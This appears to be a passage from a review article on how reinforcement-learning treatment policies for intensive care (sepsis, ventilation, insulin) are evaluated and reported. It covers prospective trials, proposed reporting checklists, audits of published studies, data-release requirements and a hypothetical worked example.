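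The VASSPR trial, described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial*, tests timing more directly. It assigns whole hospitals to one of two strategies, and the hospitals switch between them. Doctors add vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine under one strategy and 0.4 under the other. These thresholds lie on either side of the medians for the OVISS rule (0.20) and for the doctors in OVISS (0.37). A better result with the lower threshold would support earlier vasopressin in general, but it would not show that an algorithm can pick the right moment for each patient.

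### From simulated patients to real ones

*Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "bedside" evaluation to mean a test on digital twins, which are computer models of patients with acute respiratory failure. Its policy did better than other offline methods in this test, but the test involved no actual patients and has the limits of any simulator.

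Researchers can also ask clinicians to judge a policy's advice before anyone follows it. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* notes that in such studies, the advice of sepsis policies has often seemed spurious, even when retrospective evaluation suggested that following it would reduce deaths. This may be because the records contain little usable information about what the treatments do. In the paper's own experiments, adding the treatments to a model that predicts changes in severity did not significantly improve the predictions.

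Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, built RL-DITR, a system that adjusts insulin doses for hospital patients. They used records from 12,981 patients to train a model of how blood glucose responds to insulin, then trained a policy by having it try doses on that model. They also trained the policy to imitate clinicians so that its doses would stay within a reasonable range.

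The researchers tested the system in stages. First, a panel of experts set reference doses for 40 patients, and the researchers measured how far the doses chosen by the system and by 15 doctors were from these. The average error was 1.18 units of insulin for the system, 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior doctors. These errors measure agreement with experts rather than benefit to patients. After another test inside a hospital's computer system, the researchers ran a trial with 16 patients.

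During the trial, average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, which met the preset goal, and no patient had severe low blood sugar. The trial had no control group, because all 16 patients received doses guided by the system. Patients admitted with high glucose usually improve on ordinary insulin treatment too, and some of the fall may have been chance variation after unusually high readings. The trial shows that doctors can use such a system on a ward without obvious harm in a small group, but not that it works better than usual care.

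A randomised trial, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025), compared insulin dosing by an AI system with dosing by senior physicians in patients with type 2 diabetes at several hospitals. It isn't certain that the system uses reinforcement learning. Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reports that glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the physicians, a difference of 2.7 percentage points with an interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The researchers had decided in advance that the system would count as *non-inferior* if it was no more than 6 points worse. The interval excludes a deficit that large, but it doesn't show that the system was better. EMJ's *Is AI Safe and Effective in T2D Insulin Titration?* adds that the trial lasted only five days and that the patients' diabetes was relatively well controlled.

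Insulin dosing is an easier case than sepsis treatment. Glucose responds within hours and staff measure it several times a day, so they can notice and correct a bad dose. A short trial can also use glucose as its main result, whereas a sepsis trial can't rely on blood pressure in the same way.

### Prospective doesn't always mean randomised

The best-known prospective result for AI in sepsis is for TREWS, an alert that identifies patients who may have sepsis but leaves treatment to their doctors. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters, in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when the alert went unaddressed. But clinicians weren't randomly assigned to respond, and they may have responded faster to patients with clearer symptoms or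 when the ward was less busy. The same problem affects studies that compare outcomes by whether clinicians agreed with a treatment policy, and collecting data prospectively doesn't remove it.

None of these studies shows that a learned treatment policy reduces deaths. No policy influenced care in OVISS, VentPilot or the steroid study, and the two insulin trials were designed to measure glucose. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the OVISS researchers plan to use their model in real clinical settings, and Kalimouttou and colleagues write that bedside use first requires randomised trials.

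Such a trial would have to be large. About 41% of the patients in OVISS's external databases died. If a policy lowered the risk of death by a tenth, to about 37%, a trial would need roughly 4,500 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, almost three times as many as CLASSIC or CLOVERS enrolled. If it lowered the risk by a twentieth, as in the pooled vasopressin trials, the trial would need about 18,000. Patients can't benefit from the policy if their doctors would have chosen the same treatment, so the more often the policy and doctors agree, the larger the trial has to be.

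## What should a study report, and do studies report it?

Without a trial, readers can judge a learned policy only by what its developers report. Researchers have made at least four proposals for what developers should report. None came from a formal consensus process, and nobody appears to have tested whether studies that follow them reach more reliable conclusions.

### Four proposals

The earliest is a three-page comment that appeared about three months after the AI Clinician paper and shares three of its authors. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, give readers three questions to ask about any study:

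- Did the algorithm have access to every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions?
- How many patients did the evaluation really use, after discounting those whose treatment differed from the policy?
- Will the policy behave as intended with future patients?

The questions are based on expert judgement and examples, and they have no set thresholds for passing. Gottesman and colleagues expect learning from records to be more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments, because the effective sample size is largest when a policy resembles what doctors already do. They also warn that a policy may stop working within a year, even in the same hospital, if standards of treatment change.

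Luo and colleagues based their recommendations for researchers on their comparison of ten sepsis policies. They want every study to include a supervised-learning baseline and naive baselines, report results for patient subgroups, and try several behaviour models and ways of calibrating them. They also encourage newer estimators, but caution that these measure the variance of an estimate without reducing it. The recommendations come from one dataset. They have no separate item on the time step or the reward, although changing the reward changed the rankings in the same study.

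Rhee proposed a checklist of six steps, two of them with clear numerical limits:

| Step | Check | Result in Rhee's own stroke study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report FQE, and don't interpret the Q-values from training alone if they are at least twice as large | Q-values from training were 5 to 131 times as large |
| 2 | Effective sample size of at least 10% of patients | Failed, with 0.21% under the original reward and 2.5% under the adjusted one |
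| 3 | E-value for unmeasured confounding | 18.37 for a gain that later disappeared |
| 4 | Remove the patient's baseline prognosis from the reward | The gain was no longer statistically significant |
| 5 | Repeat the analysis without reinforcement learning | Little or no benefit |
| 6 | Check whether results for subgroups are stable | A difference by stroke severity remained, but one between hospitals disappeared |

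Rhee derived the steps from problems in that one study and leaves external validation to future work. The checklist is meant to put "seven evaluation pitfalls" from the 2019 comment into practice, but the comment has three questions. Rhee takes the 10% limit from a 2007 paper by Kang and Schafer on estimating a population mean from incomplete data, which doesn't involve a sequence of decisions. Step 2 also tests whether FQE and a doubly robust estimate agree to within 0.02. That tolerance is about twice the largest gain Rhee found for three-month outcomes, so two estimates could pass and still disagree about whether the policy is better than the doctors.

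*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026), a single-author narrative review, makes the broadest proposal: an "evidence card", a structured record of what a study established, under which assumptions, and what remains unknown. Zhao asks researchers to state who makes the decision and how often, whether the data record treatments ordered or treatments delivered, and which variables were unavailable when the decision was made. The card should also list every part of the reward, report at least two kinds of off-policy evaluation, and give the share of decisions for which the data provide no reliable support. It has no pass marks or total score.

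Two of Zhao's requests address problems that the other proposals largely miss. Zhao wants researchers to make sensitivity to the reward a main analysis, because if a small change in the reward weights completely changes the policy, the goal isn't properly specified. Roggeveen and colleagues' ventilation study supports this, since 44% of its apparently good policies failed under other reward weights. Zhao also wants researchers to describe the policies they rejected during development, so that readers could see how many candidates the reported policy was chosen from and other teams could avoid repeating the failures.

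None of the four proposals explicitly recommends estimating the value of the doctors' own policy and comparing it with the average reward observed in their patients. This simple check would have exposed the implausible values in the steroid study.

### How published studies fare

Rhee applied the checklist to three widely cited papers: the AI Clinician, a 2024 sepsis study by Choi and colleagues, and a 2025 study of coronary artery disease by Ghasemi and colleagues. None reported FQE or an equivalent model-based estimate. The AI Clinician and the coronary study used only WIS, and Choi and colleagues compared matched patients. None reported an effective sample size or an E-value, and none removed baseline prognosis from the reward.

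One person checked three papers, and a missing analysis doesn't prove that a result is wrong. Rhee also criticises highly cited studies for relying on Q-values from training, but by Rhee's account these three used other methods, so that criticism doesn't apply to their results. The checklist also has no item for external validation or naive baselines, so it leaves out two strengths of the AI Clinician paper, which tested the policy on a second database and reported the value of giving no drug.

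Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2023), in *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, carried out a much larger audit. They reviewed 79 studies of intensive-care treatments that change over time, 31 of which used reinforcement learning. Reviewers independently scored 1,183 items and agreed on 86% of them before settling the rest by discussion. They looked for the parts of a target trial and for the three causal assumptions:

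| What the study reported | Share of the 79 studies |
|---|---|
| Eligibility criteria | 99% |
| Outcome | 99% |
| Treatment strategies, in full | 82% |
| Follow-up period, in full | 80% |
| Analysis plan, in full | 58% |
| All five parts of a target trial | 38% |
| No unmeasured confounding, mentioned or checked | 68% |
| Positivity, mentioned or checked | 32% |
| Consistency, mentioned | 11% |
| All three assumptions | 9% |

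The studies that used reinforcement learning left out the assumptions more often than the others, although they typically had far more patients (a median of 9,782 compared with 1,498). Of the 26 that used data from real patients, only 14 evaluated the policy by importance sampling, a model-based method or a doubly robust estimator. Nine relied entirely on a "U-curve", a plot of mortality against the difference between the recommended and actual doses, which shows only an association. Two reported no evaluation of the policy.

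Incomplete analysis plans matter because the method of adjustment can change the result. Smit and colleagues compared two estimates from each of 16 studies. One adjusted only for the patient's condition at the start, and the other also adjusted for later changes that earlier treatment could have caused. The fuller adjustment reversed the direction of the effect in three studies, moved it towards zero in eight and away from zero in two, and made little difference in three. Readers can't interpret an estimate without knowing which adjustment the researchers made.

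*Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?* (2023) is a systematic review of 18 journal articles and 18 conference papers found by searches up to March 2022. All the articles reported that the learned policy did better than clinicians in retrospective data. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as high in every article they assessed, mainly because of how the researchers evaluated the policy. The states, actions, rewards and training methods also varied widely.

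Selective reporting and publication probably help explain why every study found an improvement. Reporting the best of many policies biases results upward. A study in which no policy beat the doctors may also never be published, which is another reason to report rejected policies.

Later reviews don't show whether reporting has improved. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (2025) covers 46 studies from 2014 to 2024 and describes their algorithms, medical specialties and outcomes. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) classifies studies by algorithm, outcome and challenges. Nobody seems to have counted how many studies of learned treatment policies publish the complete reward, include a naive baseline or release their code.

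Individual studies sometimes report more. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* gives the results of three estimators for both the learned policy and the clinicians, so readers can see how much the estimators disagree.

### What general medical guidelines cover

Many medical journals ask authors to follow a reporting guideline, and several guidelines apply to AI. Each is for a particular kind of study:

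| Guideline | Type of study | Missing for a policy learned from records |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Development and testing of prediction models | Treatment options, reward, and the value of a policy that nobody followed |
| TARGET | Observational studies that explicitly emulate a target trial | How researchers trained the policy and chose it from many candidates |
| DECIDE-AI | Early, small-scale use of AI decision support with patients | Retrospective learning and off-policy evaluation |
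| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials of treatments or services that involve AI | Retrospective learning and off-policy evaluation |

The BMJ's *Research Methods & Reporting* section describes TRIPOD+AI as guidance for clinical prediction models that use regression or machine learning. TRIPOD+AI is useful for parts of a reinforcement learning study, such as the model that predicts which treatment a doctor will choose, but it doesn't cover how to evaluate a policy that nobody followed. EQUATOR Network's *TRIPOD statement* page lists further versions for clustered data and large language models, but these don't cover it either.

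TARGET, published as *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, is the reporting guideline that best fits these studies. Its developers reviewed existing studies, surveyed 18 experts from six countries, held a three-day consensus meeting and tried out the draft with 108 people. None of the four proposals for reinforcement learning went through a similar process.

Following TARGET would require one extra step, because researchers describe the treatment strategies in a trial protocol before the trial begins, and a learned policy doesn't exist until training ends. They could train the policy first and leave it unchanged, then write the protocol of a trial comparing it with usual care and emulate that trial using patients whose data weren't used in training. This would make the comparison clear, but readers would still need a separate account of the reward and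 the rejected policies.

Reinforcement learning in healthcare appears to have no consensus reporting guideline of its own. EQUATOR Network's register of planned guidelines, *Reporting guidelines under development for other study designs*, has an AI section that lists projects on cluster analysis, mental health research and foundation models for gastrointestinal endoscopy, but none on reinforcement learning. The register's most relevant entry is PRECOG, a guideline for predicting what would happen under alternative treatments. Smit and colleagues expected PRECOG to improve the reporting of causal assumptions and model evaluation. Its developers registered it in 2022, and the register still lists it as under development.

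### What shared data and code must preserve

Even a complete report doesn't let other researchers repeat the evaluation unless they have suitable data. Hospitals and researchers often simplify records before sharing them, for privacy or convenience. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, worked out how much simplification makes evaluation impossible. Their analysis covers a single decision, so each importance weight is one ratio instead of a product of ratios. They proved that the released data determine the policy's exact value if and only if all histories that look the same after simplification have the same weight. If the weights differ, the data can't determine the value, even with more patients.

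For example, suppose a hospital's full records show whether blood pressure is rising or falling, but the released data contain only a four-hour average. Half the patients with a given average have falling pressure and half have rising pressure. Doctors give a vasopressor to half of each group, while the policy gives it only when pressure is falling. The released data can't distinguish these two possibilities:

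| | Possibility A | Possibility B |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure falling | All survive with the drug, none without it | None survive with the drug, all without it |
| Pressure rising | None survive with the drug, all without it | All survive with the drug, none without it |
| Survival in the released data, with and without the drug | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| Survival under the policy | 100% | 0% |

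The weight for the vasopressor is 1 / 0.5 = 2 when pressure is falling and 0 when it is rising. If the policy ignored the trend, the two weights would be equal and the average would be enough. The average could also be enough to compare two policies that respond to the trend in the same way but otherwise treat patients differently, even if neither policy's value could be determined.

Leaving out a confounder can have the same effect. If a hospital had recorded the mottled skin in the earlier example but removed it before sharing the data, nobody could have evaluated the low-dose policy correctly.

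The result also suggests that a hospital could protect privacy by withholding the detailed history and publishing only groups of patients with the same weights. But this would support only the evaluations the hospital had planned for, because a new policy might depend on differences the groups no longer show. A public database meant for future research therefore has to keep much more detail.

When exact evaluation isn't possible, Lee and colleagues' method can reduce the uncertainty by adding a label with a limited number of categories to each released record. In 24 tasks using KuaiRec, a dataset of video recommendations, labels with up to 64 categories reduced the average uncertainty in comparisons between policies by a median of 93%. But the method's guarantee holds only if the behaviour policy is the same for all histories that share a released record. Hospital data often won't meet this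 condition, since doctors respond to details that a summary leaves out. The theory also assumes that the behaviour policy is known and that the full history contains every confounder, and it doesn't cover a sequence of 18 decisions.

For sepsis, a data release should keep the original measurement and treatment times as well as any four-hour summary. It should also include the estimated probability of each treatment at each step, so that others can recalculate the importance weights and the effective sample size.

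Studies should release their code because small details can change the result. For example, the printed probabilities of Luo and colleagues' weighted policy don't seem to match its scores, and readers can use their public code to look for the reason. A useful code release would include the patient selection, dose levels, full reward function, data split, behaviour model and final policy. In the stroke study, the registry's rules prevent Rhee from sharing patient data, so Rhee plans to release the code with synthetic examples. Other researchers could then inspect the method but would need permission to use the registry to reproduce the results.

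Pollard, Sounack and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories*, also plan a checklist for reporting the code behind studies of prediction models. Parts of it should apply to reinforcement learning, but prediction models have no reward function or target policy to document.

### Could fixed rules make research worse?

Luo and colleagues call for uniform standards, which are needed in areas such as sepsis research, where studies use many incompatible scores. Setting thresholds in advance also makes it harder for researchers to choose whichever one favours their policy, but a poorly chosen threshold can encourage poor research.

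Rhee's 10% rule measures the effective sample as a share of all patients, but the precision of an estimate depends mainly on the effective sample's absolute size. A study of 200 patients would pass with an effective sample of 20, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±18 percentage points if about 80% of patients survive. Rhee's study of 44,894 patients would fail with an effective sample of 4,000, although the interval would be about ±1 point.

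The 10% rule also favours long time steps, because weights multiply over fewer decisions. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, 5 of the 32 tests had an effective sample size of at least 10% of the test patients, and all five used eight-hour data. Researchers who wanted to pass could therefore choose eight-hour steps, even though long steps hide more of what doctors responded to. They could also choose a policy that barely differs from current practice, which would make the evaluation more precise but leave the policy less room to improve care.

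The limit on Q-values from training also depends on the numbers researchers choose for the reward. Suppose FQE estimates 55% survival and the Q-values from training imply 60%. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, these become values of 10 and 20, so the training estimate is twice as large and can't be interpreted alone. With rewards of 100 and 0, the values are 55 and 60, which are within the limit. Comparing estimates of the policy's advantage over the doctors would avoid this problem, but that advantage is often so close to zero that a tiny disagreement produces a large ratio.

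Requiring a single standard formulation carries a similar risk. Four-hour steps became customary in sepsis research without strong evidence that they were best. If journals had required the AI Clinician's formulation in 2019, that would have included its four-hour steps and open-ended top fluid level, and researchers testing alternatives would have found it harder to publish.

Using a standard formulation as a reference would avoid much of this. Researchers could run their method on it, so that others can compare results, and again on the formulation they consider clinically best. Journals could require studies to report the effective sample size without requiring a particular value, and expect weaker claims when it is low. Zhao's card fits this approach because it reports disagreement between estimators as a result. However, authors and reviewers would still have to decide how much evidence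 is enough, and they may be too generous.

### A worked example

A hypothetical study shows how the proposals could work together. Researchers train a policy for fluids and vasopressors on patients from one hospital and test it on another 2,000 patients, of whom 80% survived at least 90 days. The reward is 100 for survival and 0 for death, without discounting, so a policy's value is its estimated survival rate as a percentage.

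| Item | What the study reports | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Advice every four hours for 72 hours, which doctors can override | Zhao |
| Treatment data | Doses actually delivered, with no measurements from after the decision | Zhao |
| Eligibility | Adults at the onset of septic shock, including those whose treatment doctors later withdrew | TARGET |
| Missing information | Skin mottling and bedside ultrasound, which doctors used but the data omit | Gottesman and colleagues |
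| Reward sensitivity | Advantage over doctors of 4 points for survival at 90 days and 1 point at 28 days | Zhao |
| Two kinds of evaluation | FQE 84 (95% interval 79 to 89), WIS 90 (82 to 98) | Zhao |
| Q-values from training | 97, or 1.15 times the FQE value | Rhee, step 1 |
| Effective sample size | 60 of 2,000 patients, or 3% | Rhee, step 2 |
| E-value | 1.8, for a fall in deaths from 20% to 16% | Rhee, step 3 |
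| Reward adjusted for prognosis | Advantage of 1 point (−4 to 6) | Rhee, step 4 |
| Naive baseline | WIS 92 for never giving a vasopressor | Luo and colleagues |
| Supervised baseline | FQE 83 for a policy that imitates the doctors | Luo and colleagues |
| Subgroups by SOFA on arrival | Advantage of 5 points (−1 to 11) below 8, and 2 points (−6 to 10) at 8 or above | Luo and colleagues |
| Rejected policies | 59 of 60, including 11 that withheld vasopressors at dangerously low blood pressure | Zhao |
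| Shared data | Original event times and the estimated probability of every treatment at each step | Lee and colleagues |
| Stage reached | Retrospective analysis in one hospital | Zhao |

The rest of the table makes it hard to believe that the policy would raise survival from 80% to 84%, or even to 90%, although an abstract could truthfully report either estimate. Never giving a vasopressor scores higher than the learned policy by WIS, so the WIS estimate probably reflects which patients were less ill. A policy that imitates the doctors should have a value of about 80, but FQE gives it 83, so up to three of the learned policy's four extra points could be estimation error. The Q-values from training satisfy Rhee's limit even though they imply that only 3% of patients would die. These results could help the researchers decide what to investigate next, but they don't support using the policy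 to treat patients.
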